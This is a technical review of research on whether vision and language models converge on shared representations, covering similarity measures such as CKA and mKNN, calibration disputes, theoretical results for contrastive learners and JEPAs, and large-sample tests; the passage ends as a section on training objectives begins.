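Vision models probably agree more when they share an architecture. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement by how well a linear regression predicts one model's vectors from another's. Among ConvNeXt convolutional networks, agreement rose steadily with ImageNet accuracy, which supports Huh and colleagues' result with a different measure. But across 51 models from four architecture families, agreement was substantially lower between families than within them. A group of strong models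 may therefore agree closely partly because they share an architecture.

### The comparison with language models

If models trained on the same images converge, they may just be getting better at capturing the quirks of those images. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) points out that convergence between models trained on different types of data is harder to explain this way. Huh and colleagues therefore also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. They found each image's ten nearest neighbours among the images and each caption's ten nearest neighbours among the captions, then took the highest mKNN over all pairs of layers.

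The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models. CLIP's image encoders matched best, unsurprisingly, since they learned from captions. They matched less well after further training to classify ImageNet images. But scores only reached 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

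Later tests, including the calibrated ones by Gröger and colleagues, have narrowed the claim. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between performance and similarity depends on measuring similarity by nearest neighbours, although Yu and colleagues also found a link using regression.

### Many tasks leave few solutions

Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures that could produce convergence. The first is the number of tasks. An encoder that only has to tell day from night can rely on average brightness. If it also has to tell dogs from wolves and judge distances, brightness is no longer enough. Each additional task rules out some representations, so two encoders that solve many tasks have less room to differ. Many training objectives amount to a large number of tasks. For example, a masked autoencoder solves a new reconstruction problem for every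 random mask.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this argument on small transformers, using an artificial "world" made up of the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. The transformers received only the names of cities (as code numbers) and the answers to seven types of geometric question, such as the distance between two cities or whether two line segments cross. They never received the coordinates.

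Models trained on one type of question arranged the cities in very different ways, sometimes even when only the random starting weights differed. Models trained on two or three types were much more alike, even if they had no type in common. Their average CKA levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers Park examined. Better performance can't explain this, because the models trained on one type were highly accurate on their own tasks, except for one type of question that no model learned when trained on it alone.

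Park describes the result as partial evidence, since all the models had the same architecture. All seven tasks also depended on the same two numbers per city, so one solution could work for all of them. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that convergence requires tasks that together cover all the variables underlying the data. The tasks used to train DINOv3, V-JEPA and CLIP cover different variables, and only V-JEPA's involves motion directly. If the paper is right, the three models should agree on what all three tasks require, but little follows about the other variables.

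### Larger models can reach a common solution

The capacity argument assumes that one representation is best for a given loss. Small networks may be unable to compute it and learn different approximations instead. Larger networks can approximate it more closely, so their representations should also be more similar to each other.

More capacity should make networks trained with different losses more alike only if roughly the same representation is best for all of them. Huh and colleagues state this condition, but they don't show that it holds for any particular set of losses. If CLIP's best representation discards the position of a cup and DINOv3's best patch tokens keep it, more capacity would bring each encoder closer to its own optimum and could make the two less alike.

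Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied how model size affects individual neurons. They compared image generators with three families of encoder: OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP), DINOv2 and the masked autoencoder Pixio. They counted two neurons in different networks as shared if each was the other's closest match, measured by the correlation of their activity across 50,000 images. In models from 80 million to 5 billion parameters, the number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the fraction of neurons that are shared falls by about 60%. Untrained networks had very few matches, and the number did not rise systematically with size.

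Larger models thus have more matching neurons, but these make up a smaller fraction of the total. Their representations don't necessarily diverge, though. Dravid and colleagues suggest that the most useful features each get their own neuron, which makes them easy to match, while less useful features share neurons in mixtures that differ between networks. Two encoders could therefore contain the same information even if few of their neurons match.

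*The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) compared encoders on images of galaxies. It found that larger DINOv3 models were less similar to the average of the other models and more similar to the largest DINOv3 model, which had been their teacher. In this family, extra capacity seems to have helped the smaller models copy their teacher.

### Training favours simple solutions

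Huh and colleagues argue that training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger networks. This would counteract the variety that extra capacity might otherwise bring, since a larger network can compute more representations that solve the same tasks. The preference for simplicity comes partly from deliberate penalties, such as weight decay, which keeps the weights small, but some of it seems to arise without any penalty.

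Yu and colleagues offer some support. They measured local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a vector's nearest neighbours spread out. Within the ConvNeXt family, larger models had lower local dimension (a correlation of −0.76 with the logarithm of model size), and so did models trained on more images. Models with lower local dimension also agreed more with each other. These are correlations, though, and the researchers say the mechanism is unclear.

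Two representations can also be equally simple and still arrange images differently. Average local dimension did not differ systematically between the four architecture families, yet models from different families agreed much less than models from the same family. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), which covers 162 models, found that neither architecture, objective nor training data alone explains which parts of a representation recur across models.

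### What an idealised contrastive learner would converge to

Huh and colleagues use a simplified world to work out what the common representation would be, since the three pressures don't determine it. This world is a sequence of separate events. Each event produces exactly one observation in each modality, such as one image and one sentence, and different events never produce the same observation.

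A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations. Some are positive pairs, which occurred close together in time, with probability P(a, b). The others are negative pairs, drawn independently with probability P(a)P(b). The learner has to tell which kind each pair is. If a fraction q of all pairs is positive, the odds that a given pair is positive are

q · P(a, b) / [(1 − q) · P(a) · P(b)].

The loss is lowest when the dot product of the two vectors equals the logarithm of these odds:

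f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ] + log [ q / (1 − q) ].

The last term is the same for every pair. The term before it is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Suppose a randomly chosen member of a positive pair is a dog 2% of the time and a leash 1% of the time. The pair "dog, leash" would then make up 0.02% of pairs by chance. If it makes up 0.1%, its PMI is log 5, or about 1.6.

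Events and observations match one to one, so two images occur together as often as the two events behind them, and as often as the two corresponding sentences. An image encoder and a text encoder trained separately in this way would therefore learn the same table of similarities, apart from a constant. The table depends only on which events occur together, so both claims of the hypothesis would be true in this world.

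The derivation also requires that vectors with the right dot products exist. Huh and colleagues prove that they do in a sufficiently "smooth" world, but their condition is strict. Among other things, no two different events can occur together more often than chance, but the dog and the leash do. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Huh and colleagues expect that convergence doesn't need an exact match.

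"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" illustrates the idea with colours. The paper calculates the PMI of each pair of colours from 300,000 pairs of nearby pixels in small photographs, then places the colours in a three-dimensional space so that those that often occur together are close. It also places 20 colour words in such a space, using the distances between the words in two language models. Both layouts resemble a standard map of how people perceive colour. One of the language models learned by predicting missing words, not by contrastive training, so the result may extend beyond contrastive learners. But 20 colours are a small sample of what an encoder has to represent.

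Of the three encoders, only CLIP is trained with a contrastive loss. The derivation covers both CLIP's task of choosing the matching caption among N and SigLIP's task of deciding whether each image and caption match. But CLIP's positive pairs consist of an image and a caption, so the optimum determines the similarities between images and captions but not, by itself, the similarities among images, which a comparison with DINOv3 would measure. The derivation doesn't apply to DINOv3 or V-JEPA because they have no negative pairs.

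### The theorem on JEPAs

In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proved a similar result without negative pairs. They also start from a finite set of scenes z. In each modality, training uses positive pairs of observations, x and x′, and minimises the average squared distance between their vectors,

L(f) = E ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖².

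The version they analyse most fully requires each of the k dimensions to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and to be uncorrelated with the others. These constraints rule out the degenerate solution of giving every input the same vector.

If every observation identifies its scene, an encoder of photographs and an encoder of captions each assign a vector to every scene. The loss then depends only on these vectors and on how often each pair of scenes occurs together in training. If these frequencies are the same for photographs and captions, both encoders minimise the same function. If this function has only one minimum, apart from rotations and reflections, both encoders learn the same representation up to a single rotation or reflection. The distance between any two scenes is then the same in both encoders, so CKA and mKNN would both be 1.

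To show when there is only one minimum, Balestriero and LeCun treat the scenes as a network in which links are stronger between scenes that training pairs more often. The network's matrix has the entries

K(z, z′) = π(z, z′) / √(p(z) p(z′)),

where π(z, z′) is the probability of the pair and p(z) that of the scene. The best encoder uses the eigenvectors of K with the k largest eigenvalues, leaving out a trivial one that is the same for every scene. These directions separate groups of scenes that have few links between them. The solution is unique up to rotation if there is a gap between the last eigenvalue the encoder uses and the next one. With a tie, it would be arbitrary which direction to keep.

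The theorem thus rests on these assumptions:

- The number of scenes is finite, and every observation fully identifies its scene.
- Both modalities pair the same scenes, equally often.
- Data are unlimited and training reaches the best possible solution.
- The loss compares the two vectors directly, with no learned predictor in between.
- The best solution is unique up to rotation.

If the two modalities pair scenes differently, agreement is no longer exact but the error has a limit. For matrices K₁ and K₂, the typical distance between the two representations, after the best rotation, is at most

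(2√2 / δ) · ‖K₁ − K₂‖,

where δ is the gap between the eigenvalues and ‖·‖ is the root of the summed squared entries. The more similar the pairs, the closer the representations have to be.

Real observations also contain details that don't belong to the scene, such as a photograph's camera angle or a caption's wording. Two photographs or two captions of one scene share only the scene, so these details don't help to match them. Balestriero and LeCun call such pairs "good views". Two crops of one photograph also share its angle and lighting, and two fragments of one caption share its wording. Encoders trained on these "bad views" may use some of their k dimensions for such details, and no rotation can match those dimensions to another modality.

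In the experiments, better pairs did lead to more agreement. An image encoder learned from 29,000 photographs, and several text encoders learned separately from the photographs' captions. The mKNN between the image encoder and a text encoder was 0.062 if the text encoder had learned from pairs of captions of the same photograph, 0.047 if it had learned from pairs of fragments of one caption, and 0.042 if it had learned to predict the next word. The mKNN expected by chance was 0.01.

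On a much larger scale, a text encoder with 109 million parameters, trained on texts describing 940 million web images, scored 0.184 with DINOv2 on Huh and colleagues' Wikipedia test. The language model Qwen2.5-72B, about 660 times larger, scored 0.154. However, most of these texts came from an automatic captioner that uses CLIP's image encoder, so the data already contained some information from image-text training. In smaller runs, replacing the generated captions with paraphrases of the original text reduced the score from 0.107 to 0.060.

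Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets all the theorem's assumptions. The results support the prediction that more similar pairs bring more agreement, but the score of 0.184 is far from the perfect score the theorem gives for the ideal case.

### Whether the three encoders meet the assumptions

| | DINOv3 | V-JEPA | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive pair | crops of one photograph | visible and hidden parts of one clip | a photograph and its caption |
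| Separate observations of one scene? | no | no | yes, but the caption omits much of it |
| Direct comparison of vectors? | no, it goes through a learned head | no, it goes through a learned predictor | yes |
| Trained without the other modality? | yes | yes | no |

None of the three models meets all of the theorem's conditions. Balestriero and LeCun class DINOv2 as trained on bad views because its positive pairs are crops, and DINOv3 uses crops in the same way. V-JEPA belongs to the family named in the theorem, but the proof excludes learned predictors, which V-JEPA uses. Its pairs also come from a single recording, so they share the same camera and lighting. CLIP's pairs come closest to good views, but the theorem concerns encoders that never encounter each other's modality, and CLIP's image and text encoders are trained together.

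The distinction between good and bad views may also matter less between two vision models than between images and text. A caption doesn't contain the camera angle of a photograph, so an image encoder that represents the angle is less similar to a text encoder. But if DINOv3 and CLIP process the same photograph, the angle is the same for both, so they can represent it similarly.

An experiment with video frames fits this reading. Balestriero and LeCun trained one image encoder on pairs of different frames from a clip and another on pairs of crops from a single frame. The encoder trained on different frames agreed more with text encoders but less with DINOv2, which was also trained on crops. Its agreement with DINOv2 was 0.132, compared with 0.144 for the encoder trained on crops. Agreement between two vision encoders may therefore depend more on whether their pairs are formed in similar ways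 than on how good the pairs are. Since DINOv3, V-JEPA and CLIP all form their pairs differently, the theory gives reason to expect partly similar representations, but not identical ones.

### What the inputs do not share

Huh and colleagues concede that two models can't converge fully if their inputs contain different information. A caption can't convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and no image expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech" as easily as a sentence does. Their derivation holds only if each observation contains all the information about the event it records. For other cases, they suggest that representations converge only up to a limit set by the information the inputs share and the models' capacity. As this weaker version predicts, vision and language models had more similar representations when the captions were longer and more detailed.

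According to Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Alexei Efros argues that the Wikipedia test favours convergence because its images and captions contain very similar information by design. Much of what people encounter doesn't translate so easily between images and text, which is why they visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue.

The same limit applies within vision. A single photograph rarely shows whether a door is opening or closing, while a video clip does. If V-JEPA represents the difference, a still-image encoder of any size can't match it on that point.

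Huh and colleagues also mention that convergence may have social causes. Researchers tend to build systems that imitate human abilities, and they choose designs that suit the available hardware. The best-known versions of DINOv3, V-JEPA and CLIP are all vision transformers, so some of their agreement may reflect shared engineering choices rather than the structure of the world.

### From agreement to reality

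Even perfect agreement between the models would not show what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) makes this point using the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Seeing a dog causes a certain state in a person's brain, but seeing a horse in poor light may cause the same state. If the state meant whatever causes it, it would mean "dog, or horse in poor light", and the person could never be mistaken. A state therefore needs more than a correlation with dogs to represent them.

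Encoders have a similar problem. Suppose two of them place photographs of cows close together, and nearly all the cows are standing on grass. Their mKNN would be high whether they represent cows, grass or the combination. It would also be high if both made the same mistake about a cow on a beach.

On one influential view in philosophy, a state's content depends on its function, meaning what the rest of the system uses it for. In older versions of this view, functions come from evolution, which would exclude neural networks. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning can also establish functions. Similarity scores don't show how later parts of the system use an encoder's vectors, or how that use contributes to success or failure at a task, so on this version researchers would have to trace both to find out what the encoder represents.

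Landau and Keren accept a modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their observations. They object to inferring from this that models converge on the structure of reality itself. Huh and colleagues invite the stronger reading by comparing their idea to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories come closer to the truth. But their mathematics requires only the modest reading. They note that an "event" in the derivation can be any variable that labels observations and need not have a physical meaning.

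Borrell and colleagues compared models with measurements of the world as well as with each other. They tested eleven families of models, including DINOv3, V-JEPA 2 and CLIP, on images of 45,000 galaxies whose distance, mass and rate of star formation astronomers had estimated independently. A linear map generally recovered these quantities more accurately from the representations of larger models, although almost none of the models had trained on many galaxy images. Models that did well on images from one telescope also tended to do well on images from another that records different wavelengths. Agreement between models rose with accuracy when measured by mKNN, but not when measured by CKA.

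This is better evidence about reality than agreement alone, because the models could agree with each other and still be wrong about the galaxies. But it shows only that the vectors contain information about mass or distance. By Landau and Keren's standard, researchers would also have to show that a model uses this information, for example by altering it inside the network and checking whether the output changes as it should.

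## Does the reported convergence survive stricter measurement?

The evidence that vision and language models converge rests mainly on one score, mKNN, and on about 1,000 captioned images. In 2026, several groups repeated the comparison with calibrated scores, much larger test sets and measures that also compare distances. Two models are similar if their score exceeds chance, but models converge only if the score rises as they become more capable. Nearly all the new tests still find similarity, but the rise with capability depends on the measure, the number of images and the choice of layers.

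### The trend after calibration

Gröger and colleagues took the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions that Huh and colleagues had used and compared 17 vision transformers with 12 language models, which gives 204 pairs. The vision models were ImageNet-21k classifiers, masked autoencoders, DINOv2, CLIP, and CLIP after further training as a classifier. For each pair, the researchers calibrated the highest score over all combinations of layers. Then they calculated how closely the scores followed the capability of the language model:

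| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (DINOv2 only, 48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Calibration barely changed the results for the neighbour-based scores, whose null baseline is low, but the correlations for scores that use all the distances fell by about half or more. Gröger and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent global convergence arose because more capable models are wider and deeper.

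The trend in linear CKA weakened but did not disappear, since a correlation of 0.45 is still moderate. All 204 pairs scored above chance on both kinds of measure. Vision and language models therefore resemble each other globally, but there is much less evidence that the resemblance grows.

### Neighbours without distances

Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, that networks trained on different objectives, data and modalities converge on "shared local neighborhood relationships". Under this hypothesis, the networks come to place the same inputs near each other, but not at the same distances. For example, a photograph of a terrier may have the same ten nearest neighbours in two encoders, even if one encoder places them very close to it and the other places them much farther away. The Aristotelian claim is weaker than the platonic one, since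 encoders whose distances all match must also have the same neighbours, but the reverse isn't true.

Gröger and colleagues tested whether models agree on the distances between close neighbours, using a version of CKA in which the similarity of two vectors falls with distance as exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²). At the narrowest setting, σ = 0.1, raw scores were close to 1 but calibrated scores were about zero, and most pairs did not differ significantly from chance.

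This is weak evidence that the distances disagree. Even for two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8, which is high for two different photographs, the formula gives a similarity of about two billionths. Each image is effectively similar only to itself in both models, so CKA is close to 1 whether or not the images are shuffled. The test can therefore hardly detect agreement even if it exists.

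The trend also depended on the number of neighbours (k). It was clearest at k = 10, while at k = 100 the scores levelled off among the larger models. Greater capability thus mainly improved agreement about which images were in the closest 1%.

### Larger test sets

The closest 1% of 1,024 images may not be very close. In such a small collection, the best match for a lighthouse might be a beach. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, in *Back into Plato’s Cave*, therefore kept the 1,024 images and captions as queries but searched for their neighbours among up to 1 million pairs from Wikipedia and 15 million from LAION, a set of captioned web images. They filtered out near-duplicate images and repeated captions, which would have made agreement too easy. With 1 million candidates, the average cosine similarity between an image and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2 rose from 0.80 to 0.91.

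Agreement between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell steeply as the number of pairs grew. With k = 10, mKNN fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The fall also occurred with larger models and with machine-written descriptions of about 500 words in place of the original captions, although these descriptions raised the scores overall. The advantage of more capable language models also largely disappeared at 1 million pairs.

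A denser collection makes agreement harder. Suppose, for example, that the query is a photograph of a silver Volvo S80 from behind, with the caption "Volvo S80", and the collection contains a blue Ford, a lighthouse, a cupcake and a map. The nearest neighbour in both the vision model and the language model is the Ford, the only other car, so mKNN with k = 1 is 1. Now suppose the collection also contains a silver Toyota from behind and another Volvo S80 from the front. The nearest neighbour in the vision model is now the Toyota, which looks almost the same, and in the language model it is the other Volvo, which has the same name. mKNN drops to 0, although neither model has changed and both new neighbours are better matches than the Ford.

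### What the fall means for convergence

A fixed k becomes a stricter test as the collection grows. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 images but less than a millionth of 15 million. When Koepke and colleagues set k to 1% of the collection instead, the score stayed fairly stable. They take this as a sign that the models share coarse structure, such as broad categories, but organise the details differently.

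The fall looks less dramatic when the scores are compared with chance. A score of 0.135 among 1,024 pairs is about 14 times the chance level, while 0.008 among 15 million is about 12,000 times. However, Koepke and colleagues found that most of the few matches left in the largest collections were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, so the second ratio probably overstates the agreement.

They examined fine detail more directly on ImageNet, where every image has a class label. The queries were 1,000 images, one per class, and the language model, OpenLLaMA, received descriptions averaging 981 words. With 49 candidate images per class, DINOv2's nearest neighbour came from the right class for 46.1% of the queries and OpenLLaMA's for 58.0%, but the two models had the same nearest neighbour for only about 11%. With one candidate per class, their nearest neighbours matched for 23.1% of the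 queries. Both were correct for only 11.7%, and the other matches were shared mistakes, such as pairing a bookshop with a library.

Koepke and colleagues interpret the 11% as a sign that the models organise the images within a class differently. But 11% is also more than agreement on classes alone would produce. If both models always chose the same class and then each picked one of its 49 images at random, they would choose the same image about 2% of the time. The models therefore seem to share some detail within classes too, unless a few images account for a large share of both models' choices.

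Captions may explain part of the fall. An image can have many correct captions, and a caption can fit many images. When Koepke and colleagues used more captions per image or more images per caption, mKNN fell. They leave open whether the models agree less under these conditions or mKNN is a poor measure of agreement when several answers are correct.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, an October 2026 reply to this line of work, Shi, Han and colleagues argue that the fall comes at least partly from the change of scale. They measured mKNN on sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions. With k = 10, the median score for 15 vision-language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the sets grew. But scores for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by at most 4% when k was the same fraction of the set. They conclude that scores from sets of different sizes are comparable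 if k is the same fraction of each set.

The fall may still reflect a real difference between the models. Shi and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that if the positions in one model are a smooth function of the positions in the other, mKNN at fixed k should level off as the set grows. They expect it to approach zero only if one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together. The steady fall for vision-language pairs is consistent with the second case.

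The large-sample results therefore count against convergence in fine detail between vision and language models, but not against a shared coarse structure. Koepke and colleagues also question whether the trend continues. They added 36 more recent language models to the 19 that Huh and colleagues had used. More capable language models still roughly tended to agree more with DINOv2 when capability was measured by tests of text prediction and common sense, but not when it was measured by four tests of reasoning and knowledge. Some of the newer models had further training to follow instructions or to reason, so the comparison mixes different kinds of training.

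The biologist Jakob von Uexküll described each organism as living in a perceptual world (an *Umwelt*) shaped by its own senses. Koepke and colleagues suspect that models are similar. On this view, a vision model and a language model can represent the world equally well in different ways.

### Separating structure from distance

Gröger and colleagues compare mKNN, which is local and ignores distances, with CKA, which is global and depends on them. If mKNN keeps its trend and CKA loses it, either difference could be the cause. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two differences by introducing skeleton overlap, a global measure that ignores distances.

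To build the skeleton of a representation, start with all n images unconnected. Go through the pairs from the closest to the most distant, and link a pair whenever this joins two groups that are still separate. After n − 1 links, all the images are connected. The result is known as the minimum spanning tree, the network that connects all the points with the smallest total length. If T_X and T_Y are the sets of links in the two encoders, then

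skeleton overlap = |T_X ∩ T_Y| / (n − 1).

For example, suppose one encoder places a terrier at 0 on a line, a wolf at 1, a cat at 3 and a car at 10. Its links are terrier–wolf, wolf–cat and cat–car. A second encoder places the cat at −1, the terrier at 0, the wolf at 2 and the car at 9, so its links are cat–terrier, terrier–wolf and wolf–car. The encoders share one of three links, terrier–wolf, so the overlap is 1/3.

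On the same 204 vision-language pairs, skeleton overlap was above chance for every pair after calibration and generally rose with model size. You and colleagues conclude that convergence isn't limited to local neighbourhoods. They then made both mKNN and skeleton overlap sensitive to distance by giving each shared neighbour or link the weight

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ),

where D_X and D_Y are the distances between the two images in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in its model. The weight is 1 if the distances match. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. At τ = 0.1, a mismatch of 10% reduces the weight to about 0.39, and at τ = 0.01 a mismatch of only 1% does much the same.

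| τ | Share of mKNN that remains | Share of skeleton overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores have to fall as τ shrinks, so the fall alone doesn't show that the models disagree much about distance. The scores at τ = 1 and τ = 0.1 are roughly what one would expect if the distances typically differed by 10 to 20%. More importantly, the rise with model size also weakened for both measures. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which images belong together, both locally and globally, but much less on distances. Local and global agreement differed clearly only at the strictest settings. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7% of the pairs still agreed significantly on local distances and 40.2% on global ones.

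However, skeleton overlap is less global than it seems. Shi and colleagues point out that the skeleton always contains the link between each image and its nearest neighbour, because the procedure considers that link before any other link to the image, when the image is still unconnected. Across the 136 vision-language pairs they measured, these links made up about 88% of the links that the two models shared. Skeleton overlap is therefore largely another form of mKNN with k = 1, which may explain why You and colleagues found a correlation of 0.968 between skeleton overlap and mKNN.

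The remaining links join larger groups, so they are the real test of global structure. In at least 93% of the pairs, the models shared more of these links than chance would predict. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement rises with the size of the language model, so the evidence for global convergence in this sense is still weak.

### An ordering of criteria

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies reach different conclusions partly because they require different kinds of agreement. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second. For exact agreement, the main criteria form a sequence from strongest to weakest:

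| The two models agree on | Related score |
|---|---|
| every distance | none; Huh and colleagues' idealised learners agree in this way |
| every distance, up to a common factor | linear CKA |
| the order of all distances, from shortest to longest | RSA, if it uses distances |
| for each image, the order of the others by distance | none used in these studies |
| for each image, the set of its k nearest neighbours | mKNN |

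The skeleton is on a separate branch from the neighbour sets. The order of all distances determines the skeleton, but the skeleton and the neighbour sets don't determine each other, so two models can agree on one and disagree on the other. If combinations of criteria also count as criteria, the ordering with both branches forms a lattice.

The ordering shows a gap in the original argument. Huh and colleagues' mathematics describes agreement at the top of the table, but their main evidence is mKNN, at the bottom. Models can have high mKNN whether they converge in the strong sense or agree much more weakly.

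Real scores are never perfect, so researchers can't use the ordering to infer one score from another. A high CKA score can occur with a low mKNN score.

The Aristotelian hypothesis suggests that two models might order distances the same way and differ only in how they stretch them, with one exaggerating large distances and the other compressing them. Such stretching leaves every neighbour set intact but can lower CKA. Shi and colleagues tested this by predicting one model's squared distances from the other's. Allowing any increasing curve instead of a straight line explained only another 0.04% and 0.12% of the mismatch at the two depths they tested. Stretching therefore explains almost none of the difference between these vision and language models, which also order the distances differently.

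### The objection to calibrating a maximum over layers

Shi and colleagues also dispute that calibration has ruled out a rise in global agreement. The null baseline of linear CKA for a pair of layers is

√(P_X · P_Y) / (n − 1), with P = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction of the layer. P is the layer's effective dimension. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, P is 10. For pure noise of width d, the formula reduces to roughly d/(n + d). In a trained network, the effective dimension differs between layers, so some layer pairs have a much higher baseline than others.

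Calibrating a maximum subtracts roughly the highest baseline of any layer pair, even if a different pair has the highest score. Suppose a small language model has a best CKA of 0.40 with a vision model and a highest baseline of 0.10. Its calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.33. A larger language model has a best CKA of 0.45, but one of its other layers has a baseline of 0.25, so its calibrated score is 0.27, which is lower than the small model's. If the larger model's best-scoring layer has a baseline of 0.10, calibrating that layer alone would have given 0.39.

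Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language model. The table shows the rank correlation between a language model's size and its maximum CKA with a vision model, averaged over the vision models:

| Language models | Parameters | Raw | After calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
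| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score rose faster than the highest baseline. When Shi and colleagues instead chose the layer in advance, either in the middle or at the end of the network, the calibrated CKA trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that the loss of the CKA trend may come from the procedure and that global convergence remains an open question.

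Their own results complicate this explanation. For LLaMA-1, calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum should have avoided the problem, and they predicted that the trend would keep its direction, but it reversed to −0.88. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA comparisons also include only three model sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend.

The two groups also obtained different results with debiased CKA. This measure has a baseline of zero for every pair of layers, so calibration should hardly affect its trend. Shi and colleagues found that the trend changed by at most 0.06 in each family, but Gröger and colleagues report a fall from 0.65 to −0.01. One possible reason is that Gröger and colleagues pooled all language models, whereas Shi and colleagues calculated trends within families.

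Even the mKNN trend is less robust than it appears after calibration. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1. For BLOOMZ, the mid-depth trend was 0.84 for mKNN and 0.70 for CKA with clipping, but −0.92 and −1.00 without it. A few extreme values can therefore reverse the apparent effect of model size on either measure.

### Two encoders and the same photographs

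All 204 pairs compare a vision model with a language model. The vision models include DINOv2 and CLIP, but not DINOv3 or V-JEPA. Comparing two image encoders avoids some of the problems, because both receive the same photograph. No caption leaves out part of the scene, and the mismatch between many captions and many images doesn't arise.

CKA's null baseline is still a problem. Gröger and colleagues compared models of different widths within the DINOv2 family, and within a family of supervised ViTs, on the 1,024 Wikipedia images. The wider the two models were, the higher the CKA they could reach by chance (combined width and the calibration threshold had a correlation of 0.88). A high raw CKA between DINOv3 and CLIP would also need to be corrected for this. Huh and colleagues' comparison of 78 vision models largely avoids the problem by using mKNN, but it shows that agreement rises only about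 which 1% of the photographs are closest to a given one, not about finer detail.

The density of the collection could also affect how closely two image encoders agree. If DINOv3 gave more weight to a car's pose and CLIP to its make, which captions often mention, their neighbours could differ in a large collection, as in the Volvo example.

Koepke and colleagues report one large-sample test within vision. The nearest neighbours of DINOv2-base and DINOv2-giant matched 35 to 45% of the time in collections of 1,024 to 1 million images. This shows that mKNN doesn't have to fall sharply as the collection grows. However, the two models share their training objective, training data and architecture, so the result is only weak evidence about encoders trained in different ways.

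Shi and colleagues included ten pairs of vision models in their COCO experiment. With each doubling of the number of photographs, mKNN (k = 10) fell by about 14% for these pairs, compared with 33% for vision-language pairs and less than 1% for pairs of language models that differed only in their random seed. At 14% per doubling, the score falls by almost 60% between 256 and 16,384 photographs. Vision models thus agree on finer detail than vision and language models do, but their agreement also weakens as the neighbours get closer.

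These rates may not hold for larger collections. Koepke and colleagues reported a fall from 0.135 to 0.008 for a vision-language pair, which is only about 18% per doubling of the collection, although they used different images and models.

Shi and colleagues also studied how the training objective affects agreement, using two contrastive losses. One is InfoNCE, the type of loss that CLIP uses, and the other is the spectral contrastive loss. In an idealised model with a finite set of inputs and enough data, they proved that the two losses lead to the same order of distances but not to the same distances. If D is the squared distance between two inputs under the first loss and t is a constant called the temperature, the squared distance under the second is

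2(1 − exp(−D/2t)).

This curve always rises, so every neighbour set stays the same, but its flattening for large D keeps CKA below 1. The two learners would therefore fit the Aristotelian hypothesis exactly.

Real image networks did not behave this way. Shi and colleagues trained networks with each loss on 500,000 small images and compared 64 pairs. No pair met the standard for agreement on neighbour sets. The theory predicts that stretching the distances should remove all the mismatch left after a straight-line fit, but it removed only about 15%.

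## How much does the training objective change what an image encoder learns?

To isolate the effect of the training objective, researchers would have to train the same network on the same images and change only the loss. Few experiments do this with large encoders, because each one is expensive to train. Most studies instead compare existing encoders and try to separate the effect of the objective from the effects of data, size and architecture. Both kinds of study find that encoders trained with different objectives learn different representations, but the study of 162 models found that the objective alone doesn't explain which parts of a representation recur across models.

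### Matching views and reconstructing pixels

*Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) is an early like-for-like comparison of three encoders, all ViT-B/16 models trained on ImageNet without labels. DINO, the first model in DINOv3's family, and MoCo-v3, a contrastive model, learn to give similar vectors to two views of the same photograph. The third, MAE, learns to reconstruct the pixels of hidden patches.

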